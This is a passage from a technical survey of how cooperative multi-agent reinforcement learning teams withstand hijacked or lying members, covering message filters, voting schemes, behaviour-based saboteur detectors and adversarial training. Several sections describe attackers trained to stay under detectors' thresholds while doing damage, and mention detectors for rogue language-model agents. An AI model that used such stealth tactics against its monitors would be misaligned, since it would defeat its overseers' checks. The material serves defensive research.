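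In September, *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extended the approach to agents that learn a policy and a critic, and tested it on robots learning to move in formation. The proof covers estimates that are linear in the features.

Both papers assume that every agent is honest and that the attacker only tampers with messages in transit. A hijacked agent that sends the same false value to all its neighbours would pass the check, because all the copies would match. Lee and Panagou chose this weaker attacker because earlier work had shown that learning the best policy is generally impossible when the agents themselves may be Byzantine.

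### Where the guarantees stop

Processors can all agree on a value that is wrong. Lamport and colleagues gave the example of a faulty sensor, whose reading can be meaningless even if every processor uses it. Their remedy was to install several sensors that measure the same thing. Many cooperative teams have no such overlap, because agents with partial views help each other precisely by seeing different things. If only one Marine can see an enemy approaching, its report looks extreme, and a filter like W-MSR would discard it. When messages are in a learned code, filtering each number separately may also produce a combination no honest agent would send, much as it did with the reward parameters. Some later defences avoid this mixing by making decisions from different subsets of the messages and then voting over those decisions.

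A filter also cannot undo an action. The Byzantine agents in Figura and colleagues' second paper can take any action as well as lie, but the method deals only with the lies. Its goal is the best policy for the honest agents given what the Byzantine agents do, and even that policy may perform poorly. In the StarCraft attacks, a Stalker that hides from the battle sends no messages, so there is nothing to filter. Redundancy works for computers because processors that do the same calculation can outvote a faulty one before its result is used. Members of a team usually do different jobs, and each one's action takes effect at once. A separate theory is therefore needed to establish what a team can guarantee against hostile actions.

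The designer also has to choose $F$ in advance. If it is too low, a false report gets through the filter. In the earlier example with $F=1$, suppose a second bad neighbour reports 100 instead of the honest 6. The agent discards only one of the two false reports, and its filtered average rises from 5 to 28.5. If $F$ is too high, honest agents may ignore each other, as the two groups of four did with $F=2$. With $F=1$, the same eight agents would agree even if one were hostile.

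A small $F$ is easiest to justify when faults are independent, as when motors wear out at different times. It is harder to justify when members run the same software, because an intruder who can break into one can probably break into the rest. Similarly, the same input may mislead all agents built on the same language model.

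## How can an agent use messages it cannot trust?

An agent can repair suspicious messages, give them less weight, or act only on what enough messages support. Repairing and weighting work well against liars that don't know about the defence, but they come with no guarantee. Acting only on wide agreement comes with a guarantee as long as most messages are honest. However, an agent that can't be misled by a few liars also ignores true information that only a few members have.

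### Repairing false messages

Xue and colleagues, whose attack cut CommNet's return by up to 40%, also built a defence, a two-part filter between the senders and the receivers. A detector estimates the probability that each message needs repair, and a reconstructor rewrites the messages that the detector flags. They train the filter to maximise the team return against a fixed attacker, using labels that show which messages are false and what each one was before the attacker changed it. Because the detector sometimes flags honest messages, they also train the reconstructor to leave those unchanged.

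The filter restored much of the lost performance. On the easy traffic map, it raised the success rate from 87.2% to 96.4%, compared with 99.9% without an attack. CommNet's return rose nearly to its normal level. The team recovered poorly when Xue and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with a random message generator, or the detector with a random choice of sender, so both parts were necessary.

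However, the reconstructor can recover the original message only if the altered one retains some trace of it. These liars left a trace because they added a change to the honest message. A hijacked member could instead discard the honest message and send something unrelated, leaving the reconstructor nothing to rebuild from.

The filter had also learned to undo the lies of one particular liar. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and retrained the liar against it, CommNet's return fell again, by about 30% in one version of the task and 20% in the other. An attacker can find a frozen filter's weaknesses by trial and error, just as it can with a team's fixed policies.

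### Training filters and liars against each other

Xue and colleagues' answer was to treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the team loses. Their method, R-MACRL, keeps a growing collection of filters and another of attacks, and repeats four steps:

1. It tests every filter against every attack and records the average team return.
2. From these results, it works out an equilibrium: a random mix of filters and a random mix of attacks such that neither side would gain by changing its own mix.
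3. It trains a new attack against the mix of filters, and a new filter against the mix of attacks.
4. It adds both to the collections, and stops when the new ones bring no improvement.

Choosing a message filter at random can be safer than always using the same one. Suppose there are two possible attacks and two filters, each suited to a different attack. The team scores 10 when its filter suits the attack and 4 when it doesn't. If the team always uses the same filter, an attacker that knows which one can hold the score to 4. If the team instead picks either filter with equal probability, it averages 7 against either attack.

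The measured gains were smaller than in this example. R-MACRL had a higher expected return than a single filter in all six comparisons with one liar, but the CommNet returns rose only from 40.7 to 41.8 and from 31.9 to 35.4. The equilibrium also covers only the attacks found during training, so an attacker with more time or a different learning method may find one it does not cover.

### Comparing neighbours' messages

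An agent can give a message less weight instead of deciding whether to replace it. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) bases the weights on the fact that nearby agents see related things. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how values at nearby positions vary together, to learn how similar two agents' honest messages should be, given the distance between the agents.

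The agent compares three explanations for each neighbour's message. The neighbour may be truthful, in which case its message should fit the others. It may instead be describing a scene it could have seen somewhere else, or one that no agent would ever see. The agent calculates the probability of each explanation and multiplies the neighbour's contribution by the probability that the neighbour is truthful.

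In one experiment, six agents each saw a small patch of a picture and had to decide together whether it was an airplane or a car. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows how often the honest agents were right when one member was the type of liar listed.

| Liar | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Faulty, with no goal | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| Naive, unaware of any filter | 50.2% | 75.2% |
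| Cautious, keeping its messages within the normal range | 54.9% | 73.5% |
| Omniscient, trained against the filter | 50.2% | 63.5% |

Without a filter, the omniscient liar has nothing extra to know, so it is the same as the naive one. Comparing the messages with each other made a real difference, since a simpler filter that judged each message separately gave only 54.0% against a liar trained to beat it.

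The agents need to assume an upper limit on the number of liars, as they do in W-MSR. In teams of eight with two cautious liars, accuracy was 74.8% when the filter allowed for two liars and 57.8% when it allowed for only one. Allowing for three reduced accuracy only slightly, to 73.7%, so it was safer to overestimate the number of liars than to underestimate it.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested the filter on a coverage task with one selfish agent. An honest team of six covered 70.4% of the area in 58 steps. A naive liar reduced coverage to 44.5% without the filter and 64.9% with it, while a liar trained against the filter reduced it to 56.5%. Taking the median of the incoming messages instead of filtering them lowered even an entirely honest team's coverage to 50.9%, not much better than the 45.9% of a team that didn't communicate.

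Mitchell and colleagues point out that no filter can catch every liar while leaving honest teams nearly unaffected, because a liar can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to. But such a liar also does less harm, so they argue for judging a filter by the worst damage an attack can do while getting past it.

Their filter considers only one moment at a time, but an agent that remembers past messages can also collect weak evidence. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), each transmission comes with a trust value between 0 and 1, where anything below one half suggests a malicious sender. A robot subtracts one half from each value and adds up the results. A neighbour whose values average 0.45 looks almost normal in any one message, but after 100 messages its total is −5. Recent defences for teams of language-model agents, including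 those in *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) and *AEP* (2026), rate senders as well as messages.

### Checking messages against the agent's own knowledge

Suppose a message gives a target's position as (1,1), and the agent has already searched there and found nothing. The agent then has good reason to distrust the message, whatever the other messages are. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, built a method called ADMAC around this kind of check. The agent's own observations and memory give each possible action a base score, and each message then raises or lowers the scores:

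$$v = b + \sum_j w_j\, q_j .$$

Here $b$ is the list of base scores, $q_j$ is the list of changes from message $j$, and $w_j$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e$ raised to its total score.

For example, suppose the base scores are 2 for going right and 1 for going left, and a false message changes them by −1 and +3. Without the message, the agent goes left with probability 27%. With the message at full weight, this rises to 95%. At a weight of 0.1, it rises only to 35%, so the message still has some effect but no longer makes left the more likely choice.

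A second network sets the weights using the agent's observation and memory. Yu and colleagues trained it on a mixture of honest, random and deliberately harmful messages. They labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the agent would most likely have chosen without interference. The label depends on the message's effect, so an honest message counts as unreliable if it favours a different action.

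In three tasks with five agents each, ADMAC had the best overall results of four methods under four kinds of attack. But one attack only added random noise, and in the other three the attacker chose false messages for their immediate effect, so the tests don't cover an attacker that plans ahead. A version with perfect labels in place of the second network did better, which means wrong weights caused some of the remaining losses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC is weaker when messages contain unique information, since the agent then has little to check them against.

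### Voting over small groups of messages

Sun and colleagues' method, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), doesn't require the agent to tell false messages from honest ones. The agent first trains without an attacker, learning to act on its own observations and only $k$ of its incoming messages, picked at random at each step. In use, it runs the learned policy once for every possible group of $k$ messages, producing one candidate action per run. It then takes the most common candidate if the actions are separate options, such as directions to move in, or the median if they are numbers, such as speeds.

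Suppose an agent receives 8 messages, of which 2 are false, and $k=2$. Of the 28 possible pairs of messages, 15 are clean, meaning they contain no false message. If the clean pairs all yield speeds between 40 and 50 miles per hour, the median must also be in that range, even if the other 13 pairs all yield 200. With $k=3$, only 20 of the 56 groups are clean. The false messages can now influence the other 36 proposals, which are a majority, so the median is no longer guaranteed to stay within the range of the clean proposals.

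In general, for $m$ messages of which at most $C$ are false, the median is safe in this sense if more than half of the groups are clean:

$$\binom{m-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{m}{k}.$$

The table gives the numbers for 8 messages. The condition fails for three of the entries with larger groups and more liars. It also fails for $k=4$ with one false message, where exactly half the groups are clean.

| Messages per group ($k$) | Groups | Clean, 1 false message | Clean, 2 false | Clean, 3 false |
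|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 |

A vote has a different condition. The winning action must have more votes than there are groups containing a false message:

$$u_{\max} > \binom{m}{k} - \binom{m-C}{k}.$$

With $k=2$ and 2 false messages out of 8, if the winner gets at least 14 of the 28 votes, at least one clean pair must have proposed it. The agent can check this at every step by counting the votes. It doesn't need to know which messages are false, but it must assume a value for $C$.

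### How much the guarantee is worth

The guarantee for votes is that the agent takes an action that some clean group proposed, which isn't necessarily a good one. If the winner has 14 votes, 13 of them may come from pairs that the liars influenced, so the liars may be able to pick the worst action that any clean pair proposes. Sun and colleagues' bound therefore guarantees only that, when the vote condition holds at every step, an agent under attack gets at least the lowest return that its learned policy could get with honest messages and the unluckiest choice of groups.

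The median has its own weak point, because an action between two good ones can be bad. If some clean groups propose steering left around an obstacle and others propose steering right, going straight ahead is within the guaranteed range. Sun and colleagues' bound on the return allows for this by subtracting a penalty from the policy's normal value $V$:

$$V - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

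Here $\epsilon_R$ is the most that the immediate reward can differ between two actions in the range, $\epsilon_P$ is the most that their next-state probabilities can differ in total, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, $V_{\max}$ can be as high as 100, and an $\epsilon_P$ of only 0.01 then gives a penalty of 99. So with continuous actions, the guarantee about returns can be nearly meaningless, even though the guarantee about actions holds.

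The experiments were more encouraging than these bounds. Sun and colleagues used two tasks. In one, nine agents gathered food and told each other where they had seen it. In the other, ten distributors managed stock and shared what their customers had ordered. The attackers sent random messages, rearranged the reported orders, or learned to minimise one victim's reward. With $k=2$, AME's reward under one or two false messages was close to its reward under none. Under three, where the guarantee no longer applies, AME still did better than the other methods tested. Training against a learned attacker gave no more protection than having no defence.

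AME also beat an undefended agent when it used only one random pair of messages at each step. With one pair there is no vote, so some of the benefit must come from relying on fewer messages. For 8 messages, the full version with $k=2$ runs the policy 28 times per decision, which is manageable for a small team. Larger teams can sample the groups of messages at random, but then the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

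### When only one member knows

Voting blocks a true report from a single sender just as it blocks a false one. If only one of the eight senders has seen an approaching enemy, its message appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, so it can change at most 7 of the 14 votes needed. If two senders have seen the enemy, 13 pairs include at least one of their messages, which is still one too few. With three, the count rises to 18, so their reports can decide the vote.

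A better rule for combining the same eight messages would not solve this. Suppose two members report an enemy that nobody else can see. The agent may receive exactly the same messages whether they are lying or honest, so an agent that must be safe from any two liars has to disregard the report even when it is honest. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs information beyond the current messages, such as its own observations or the senders' past record.

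Whether such caution makes sense depends on how common lies are. If acting on a true warning gains 10 and acting on a false one loses 5, the agent does better on average by acting unless more than two thirds of warnings are false. AME doesn't make this comparison because it is designed for the worst case.

How much this caution hurts performance depends on the task. Yu and colleagues found that AME performed badly even without an attack, and blamed its reliance on consensus, which keeps agents from using information that only one of them has. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team with AME scored only 5.3 and 3.6 out of 100, with no attack, on two versions of Hallway, a task in which every message matters. But when Ma and colleagues added AME to their StarCraft team, its win rate without an attack rose slightly, from 81.2% to 82.2%. Nine units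 in one battle probably see much of the same scene, so losing a few messages matters less.

A smaller $k$ makes AME safer but leaves each proposal with less information. Sun and colleagues suggest removing suspected liars first so that the agent can safely use a larger $k$. With 29 messages and 3 liars, the largest safe $k$ is 5, and removing one liar raises it to 8. To find suspects, the agent works out which action each message would lead to on its own and looks for actions far from the median. In a small test, two hijacked senders stood out from six honest ones, but this detection step has no guarantee.

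Like W-MSR, AME also offers no protection against a liar's harmful actions.

### Newer defences

Ma and colleagues' defence, DMAC, aims to reduce the team's reliance on a few busy channels. An adversary learns which channels to block to hurt the team most, with a penalty for each one it blocks. The team then retrains with those channels blocked and learns to spread its communication more evenly. On a StarCraft map, the standard deviation of channel use fell from 14.0 to 9.0. The table compares the T2MAC team's win rates on that map.

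| Defence | No attack | Learned lies | Random messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 27.8% | 32.1% |
| R-MACRL | 80.9% | 33.2% | 36.7% |
| AME | 82.2% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| DMAC | 83.7% | 60.4% | 69.9% |

DMAC did best in all four of Ma and colleagues' tasks, although it was trained on missing messages, not false ones. It has no formal guarantee, and the team still lost over 20 points when an attacker learned which false messages to send. AME's weak result doesn't contradict its theorem, which covers single actions when fewer than half of the messages are corrupted, not win rates. R-MACRL slightly lowered the win rate without an attack because it sometimes altered correct messages.

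Other defences do not assume that most messages arrive intact. One is CroMAC, introduced in *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which gives agents guaranteed lower bounds on the values of their actions. Any useful guarantee of this kind has to assume a limit on how far each message can change, because an agent would learn nothing if every message could be changed to anything.

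In October 2026, Song and colleagues compared CroMAC with their own method, Herm. Herm uses fixed rules to encode observations as long lists of numbers, giving different facts very different codes so that noise rarely turns one code into another. On the four-agent version of Hallway, the strongest one-step attack reduced CroMAC's score from 99.3 to 0 and Herm's from 100 to 92.7. Herm's advantage over CroMAC was much smaller on StarCraft maps, and on one of them the same attack cut Herm's score from 67.2 to 18.6.

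People can also decode Herm's messages, which makes them easier to check than messages in a learned code. But a clear code mainly helps against interference in transit, because a hijacked member can encode a false observation as cleanly as a true one.

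## Can teammates spot the bad member from its behaviour?

Teammates can often spot a member that does serious damage, in some simulations within ten steps. They need to see what the member does and know what an honest member would probably do in its place. Detection is much harder when the saboteur knows how the others monitor it, or when members see different parts of the environment. Identifying a suspect also does little good unless the team can manage without that member.

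### Evidence per step

Suppose an observer can predict a teammate's most likely action. An honest teammate takes that action 90% of the time, and a saboteur takes it 60% of the time. The observer keeps a running total. It adds ln(0.6/0.9), or −0.41, whenever the teammate takes the expected action, and ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.39, whenever it does something else. If the teammate is a saboteur, the total grows at each step by an average of

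$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31 .$$

This average is the *divergence* of the saboteur's behaviour from honest behaviour, measured in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. The observer might raise the alarm at ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, when a saboteur would be 1,000 times more likely than an honest member to produce the record. Reaching that threshold takes about 22 steps. But a saboteur that takes the expected action 85% of the time produces only 0.012 nats of evidence per step, so the alarm takes about 560 steps, much longer than most StarCraft battles last.

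The threshold also limits false alarms. If the 90% and 60% figures are right, an honest member has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it, however long the observer watches. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses running totals with this property to test whether players in a repeated game are following an equilibrium.

### A predictor for each teammate

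In practice, nobody knows the saboteur's action probabilities in advance, so a detector usually measures only how far a member departs from normal behaviour. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) presents a detector for teams whose members choose from a fixed list of actions. Once the team is trained, each agent $i$ trains a network with memory over 20,000 ordinary episodes to predict the actions of each teammate $j$, using only agent $i$'s own observations. At step $l$, the network gives each possible action $a$ a probability $p_l^{ij}(a)$.

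Agent $i$ then sees which action $a_l^j$ its teammate took, and calculates an average over the last $w$ steps:

$$c_t^{ij} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t} \ln\frac{p_l^{ij}(a_l^j)}{\max_a p_l^{ij}(a)} .$$

The most likely action scores 0, and less likely ones score below 0. Dividing an action's probability by the highest probability allows for the observer's uncertainty, so if it considers five actions equally likely, none of them looks suspicious. The observer flags the teammate when the average score falls below a threshold.

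In the example above, with only two possible actions, an unexpected action scores ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. An honest member averages −0.22, the 60% saboteur −0.88 and the 85% saboteur −0.33. A threshold that catches the 85% saboteur will also flag some honest members by chance unless the average covers hundreds of steps.

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on four tasks. Two were the StarCraft battles 2s3z and MMM, which has ten units of three kinds on each side. The other two were Tag, in which three agents chase a prey, and Level-Based Foraging, in which five agents gather food on a grid. One member either followed a learned hostile policy or received observations altered by Lin and colleagues' method. An alarm from any one honest member counted as a detection.

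The table gives the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Hostile policy | Altered observations |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft, MMM | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Tag | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging | 0.979 | 0.873 |

On the StarCraft map MMM, where a battle can last 150 steps, detection took fewer than 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. It took up to about 20 steps when the attack started at a random moment in the first half of the battle. Detection is easy in StarCraft because a unit has more than ten possible actions, some of which an honest unit would almost never take. It is harder in Tag, which has only five actions, all about equally likely at the start of a chase.

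### Forgetting good behaviour

When a member cooperates for 100 steps and then turns hostile, its first hostile actions barely change its average behaviour over the episode, so a detector that relies on that average is slow to notice them. The detector in Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this problem. It also handles continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies to its joints.

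For these actions, the observer's network predicts a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the score is

$$z_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a_t-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1}(a_t-\mu_t).$$

If the predictions are right and an action has $d$ components, an honest member's score has mean $-d/2$ and variance $d/2$ in every situation. The observer can therefore look for a shift in the mean using *CUSUM*, a standard method that keeps a cumulative sum:

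$$C_t = \max\left\{0,\; C_{t-1} + \frac{-d/2 - z_t}{\sqrt{d/2}} - \kappa\right\}.$$

Here $\kappa$ allows for ordinary variation. The sum never falls below zero, so a long cooperative record cannot offset later low scores. A second sum tracks scores that are too high, which could expose a member that follows the predictions more closely than an honest one would.

The predictions have to capture how the parts of an action vary together. When Kazari and colleagues treated the parts as independent, the AUC for random actions in Tag fell from 0.84 to 0.53. The agents also had to watch the teammate's actions. When each agent looked only for oddities in its own observations, the AUC was at most 0.61, even for the most damaging attack.

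### Does hiding make an attack harmless?

An adaptive attacker can include the detector in its training. In the 2023 experiments, the attacker earned reward for lowering the team's return and, with a weight $\lambda$, for keeping the detector's score for it normal. A larger $\lambda$ made the attacker harder to detect and, in three of the four tasks, less harmful. In foraging, one attack did as much damage as the undisguised one, but the team detected it only about 20% of the time.

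Kazari and colleagues suggest two reasons for this failure. Members whose observations have little in common can't predict each other well. And if a task requires very precise cooperation, a small change by one member can ruin it.

They also looked for an upper limit on the damage a hidden attacker could do. They proved that the best solution to a simplified version of the attacker's problem does at least as much damage as any attack whose average score stays above the threshold. Solving the simplified problem exactly would therefore give that limit, but reinforcement learning finds only an approximate solution.

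The 2025 experiments used four simulated tasks. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package. Tag is the same chase as before, and World Comm is a chase with places to hide. In Pistonball, ten pistons move a ball. In each cell below, the first number is the attack's damage as a share of the damage from the undisguised hostile policy, calculated from the average team rewards, and the second is the AUC. "Small nudges" are slight changes to each action in the direction the member's own network rates as worse.

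| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised hostile policy | 100%, 0.996 | 100%, 0.993 | 100%, 0.995 | 100%, 0.999 |
| Random actions | 66%, 0.995 | 91%, 0.843 | 66%, 0.677 | 18%, 0.997 |
| Small nudges | 32%, 0.674 | 31%, 0.653 | 27%, 0.884 | 9%, 0.581 |
| Aware of the detector | 89%, 0.929 | 99%, 0.988 | 90%, 0.992 | 91%, 0.907 |
| Aware and more cautious | 81%, 0.954 | 88%, 0.968 | 69%, 0.912 | 61%, 0.876 |

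Kazari and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. In World Comm, random actions did two thirds as much damage as the most damaging attack but were detected with an AUC of only 0.677. In Multiwalker, the more cautious attacker did less damage than the less cautious one and was easier to detect, so it had clearly not found the best way to hide.

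*Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) studies a related problem, in which the attacker corrupts a public signal that the players use to choose their strategies, rather than controlling a player. It derives the attacks that best balance damage against stealth, and shows that a form of CUSUM is asymptotically optimal for detecting them.

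### A bound linking damage to evidence

Proposition 3.2 of Kazari and Dán (2026), *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, gives a mathematical reason why damage should be visible. Suppose one member could follow either of two policies, and these lead to team returns $V_1$ and $V_2$. Let $K$ be the divergence between the policies added up over an episode, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. Then

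$$K \ge \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{2}\,(V_1-V_2)^2 .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and returns that differ by 50, $K$ is at least 0.125 nats. The bound assumes that members see the full state, that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that the other members follow a fixed policy. Kazari and Dán state it for two hostile policies, but the reasoning also works for one hostile and one honest policy.

The published version wrongly gives the right-hand side as a bound on the average divergence per step. Its proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from a lemma that *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) states in full. The bound does hold for the discounted total. This follows from treating the episode as ending after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The expected reward at the last step is then $(1-\gamma)V$, and $K$ is the divergence between the two policies' complete records of play. By Pinsker's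 inequality, the expected last rewards can differ by at most $\sqrt{2K}$, which rearranges to the bound.

The guaranteed average per step is therefore only 0.00125 nats. Suppose a team earns 1 per step until one member makes a fatal slip, and −1 per step from then on. Raising the chance of a slip from 0.1% to 0.52% per step lowers the return by about 50, but the two policies differ by only about 0.004 nats per step. The other members would probably notice nothing until the slip happened, too late to prevent the loss.

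The bound is too weak to guarantee an alarm at 6.9 nats. Returns can differ by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, so even the largest possible loss guarantees only 2 nats, whatever $\gamma$ is. Real attacks often far exceed 2 nats, as the StarCraft results show. The bound is more useful for its purpose in Kazari and Dán's paper, which is to support training a team against attacks of differing severity because such attacks should look different.

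A large loss requires some difference in a member's behaviour, but a member can behave very differently without doing any harm.

### False alarms

If compromised members are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones even when a detector is accurate. If a member is compromised in one episode out of 1,000 and the detector wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of normal episodes, the team gets about ten false alarms for every saboteur. Strong evidence against a particular member can also be inconclusive. If one member in 1,000 is compromised, and the accused member's behaviour is 1,000 times more likely from a saboteur than from a normal member, the chance that it is a saboteur is still only about 50%.

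Larger teams have more chances to accuse an innocent member. If ten members all watch each other, there are 90 pairs of observer and suspect. If each pair produces a false alarm in 0.1% of episodes, independently of the others, at least one false alarm occurs in 8.6% of episodes.

Honest members are also likely to look stranger during an attack. A vehicle that swerves to avoid a hijacked one is behaving sensibly, but the observers' networks were trained on few such swerves. Kazari and colleagues measured false alarms only in episodes without an attack, so their results don't show how often a detector flags an honest member while another member is under attack. In the 2025 study's test of simultaneous attacks on two members, the AUC for detecting both was at least 0.983, but that test didn't count false alarms about the other members either.

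If a team changes its policy in response to an attack, honest members may also trigger alarms until the predictors are retrained, because the predictors learned how members behaved under the old policy.

### Slander

If one accusation is enough to exclude a member, a single liar can have anyone excluded. In their experiments, Kazari and colleagues counted a member as detected if at least one observer accused it, and all the observers were honest. Their 2025 paper mentions that a rule could instead require at least $u$ accusers.

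If up to $f$ members may be compromised, the number of accusers $u$ needed to exclude a member must be at least $f+1$, or the compromised members could exclude an honest one by themselves. At least $f+1$ honest members must then notice each compromised member, so the team needs at least $2f+1$ members even if everyone can see everyone else. For example, if one member may be compromised, a team of three needs both honest members to agree, while a team of five needs any two of its four honest members.

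A bad member is harder to spot when each teammate sees only part of the team. In Pistonball, each piston observes only the pistons next to it, so a piston at the end of the row has one observer. A rule that requires two accusers could never exclude that piston.

Voting doesn't stop a saboteur from making an honest member behave suspiciously. For instance, the saboteur could block a teammate's path so that the teammate does something unusual and honest observers accuse it in good faith.

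### After an alarm

Once a team has identified a suspect, it can exclude or replace that member, or the others can change how they act. Exclusion helps only if the team can do without the member. Lee and colleagues' ordinary QMIX team couldn't win on 2s3z with one unit disabled, so excluding a saboteur would not have helped. Their team trained with disrupted links usually could, so it could have gained much more from detecting a saboteur. Kazari and colleagues measured how well their detectors identify attacks, but not how well the team does after responding.

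The more a team would lose by excluding an honest member, the surer it should be that a suspect is a saboteur before excluding it. Suppose the team earns 20 when everyone is honest and 9 with a saboteur. If it earns 15 without the suspect, exclusion is the better choice when the probability of sabotage is above 45%. If it earns only 10 without the suspect, that threshold rises to 91%.

Teams of language-model agents can use a milder response because they often combine several members' answers into one. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) gives each agent a credibility score between 0 and 1, updates it based on the agent's contribution to past answers, and uses it when combining new ones. A low score reduces a bad answer's influence, but it would not stop a hijacked vehicle from driving into a junction.

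*DART* (2026) permanently excludes an agent once its recent anomaly rate reaches 0.65. Two of its simulated attackers delayed their exclusion by mixing in honest work, which lowered that rate. The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compares agents' internal activations with activations recorded during normal work, so it can be used only where the operator can read them.

Some defences, such as Sun and Wang's learner, do not identify the compromised members. The learner therefore has no suspects to exclude, and it produces no accusations that a dishonest member could exploit.

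## Can a team be trained to withstand a bad member?

A team can learn to withstand the kinds of attack it trains against, and on StarCraft maps this training usually reduces performance little or not at all when every member is honest. Protection against other attacks is less reliable. In a 2026 comparison on the map 8m, one team won 85.5% of its battles under the attack it had trained against, but only 13.5% under a newer attack. The training method built around the newer attack protects better against attacks not used in training, though its tests didn't include an attacker that was free to learn its own harmful actions.

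### A max–min problem

In adversarial training, a team practises against an attacker and looks for the policy with the best return under the worst attack:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi,q}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $q$ is an attack and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of attacks the designer allows. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains everything the compromised members could do, the inner minimum is the worst-case return, apart from the discounting. In the earlier two-action game, ordinary training picks the convention A, whereas this rule picks the safe action B.

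Designers can rarely solve the problem exactly, so they usually alternate between training the attacker against a fixed team and training the team against a fixed attacker. The second step needs no new learning method, because a fixed attack only changes how the environment responds to the team. Lee and colleagues prove this for attacks that alter both observations and actions. But alternating doesn't always lead to the max–min policy, because the team may learn to beat the latest attacker and forget how to handle earlier ones.

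### Assuming that every teammate is slightly hostile

In M3DDPG, a 2019 extension of MADDPG, each agent trains as if all the others were working against it. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that this objective is too hard to optimise directly. M3DDPG therefore uses a shortcut, which *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as replacing the critic with a locally linear function. Agent $i$ takes each teammate's action $a_j$ and moves it a small step in the direction that lowers its own value fastest:

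$$\hat a_j = a_j - \varepsilon\,\nabla_{a_j} Q_i(s, a_1,\dots,a_N).$$

In M3DDPG, each agent learns the best response to slightly altered versions of its teammates' actions. This prepares it for teammates that are slightly off, but not for a hijacked one whose actions are far from normal. In *SAJA* (2025), which uses an adapted M3DDPG as a defence, the size of the alteration, $\varepsilon$, is only 0.001.

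M3DDPG's results were mixed even in competitive games. *ROMAX* (2021) reports that M3DDPG scored better overall than MADDPG in one and slightly worse in another. According to *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019), M3DDPG's improvements didn't extend to cooperative tasks.

One possible reason is that members who each prepare for their own worst case can be too cautious as a team. Suppose two robots deliver parcels, one by the north road and the other by the south road, and exactly one road is closed. A robot delivers 5 parcels if its road is open and none if it is closed. Either robot can instead take a footpath and deliver 2 whatever happens. If each robot plans for its own worst case, both take the footpath and the team delivers 4, although taking their roads would guarantee 5.

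Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, prove that members' choices fit together if they all plan for the same worst case, the one that is worst for the team. The theorem is about uncertain environments rather than bad members, but M3DDPG has a similar coordination problem. Each member plans for a different worst case, in which it alone is honest, and at most one member can be right about that.

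### Putting adversaries in the team

Another approach is to replace some members with learned adversaries during training. *ARTS*, the method in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), replaces a fixed share of the team. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) points out that a designer rarely knows the right share in advance, and that too large a share makes the task too hard for the honest members to learn from.

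The training method RADAR randomly picks what share of the team is hostile in each phase of training, from none to nearly all. Each position in the team has an honest policy and a hostile one, and a random draw decides which positions use the hostile policy in a given episode. The honest and hostile policies learn in alternate phases. RADAR adds up the members' values instead of using QMIX's mixing network, because a sum works for any number of members.

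This training is harsh because, on average, about half the team is hostile. The published algorithm also rounds the number of adversaries up. If it was run as written, the full honest team would almost never train together, and a team of four would have no honest members in a quarter of the phases. Phan and colleagues still report that RADAR was competitive in ordinary cooperation and had better worst-case results than other methods in two tasks. They tested every team against the same set of separately trained adversaries, which makes the comparison fair, but none of those adversaries had been trained to exploit the specific team it faced.

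### Training with random failures

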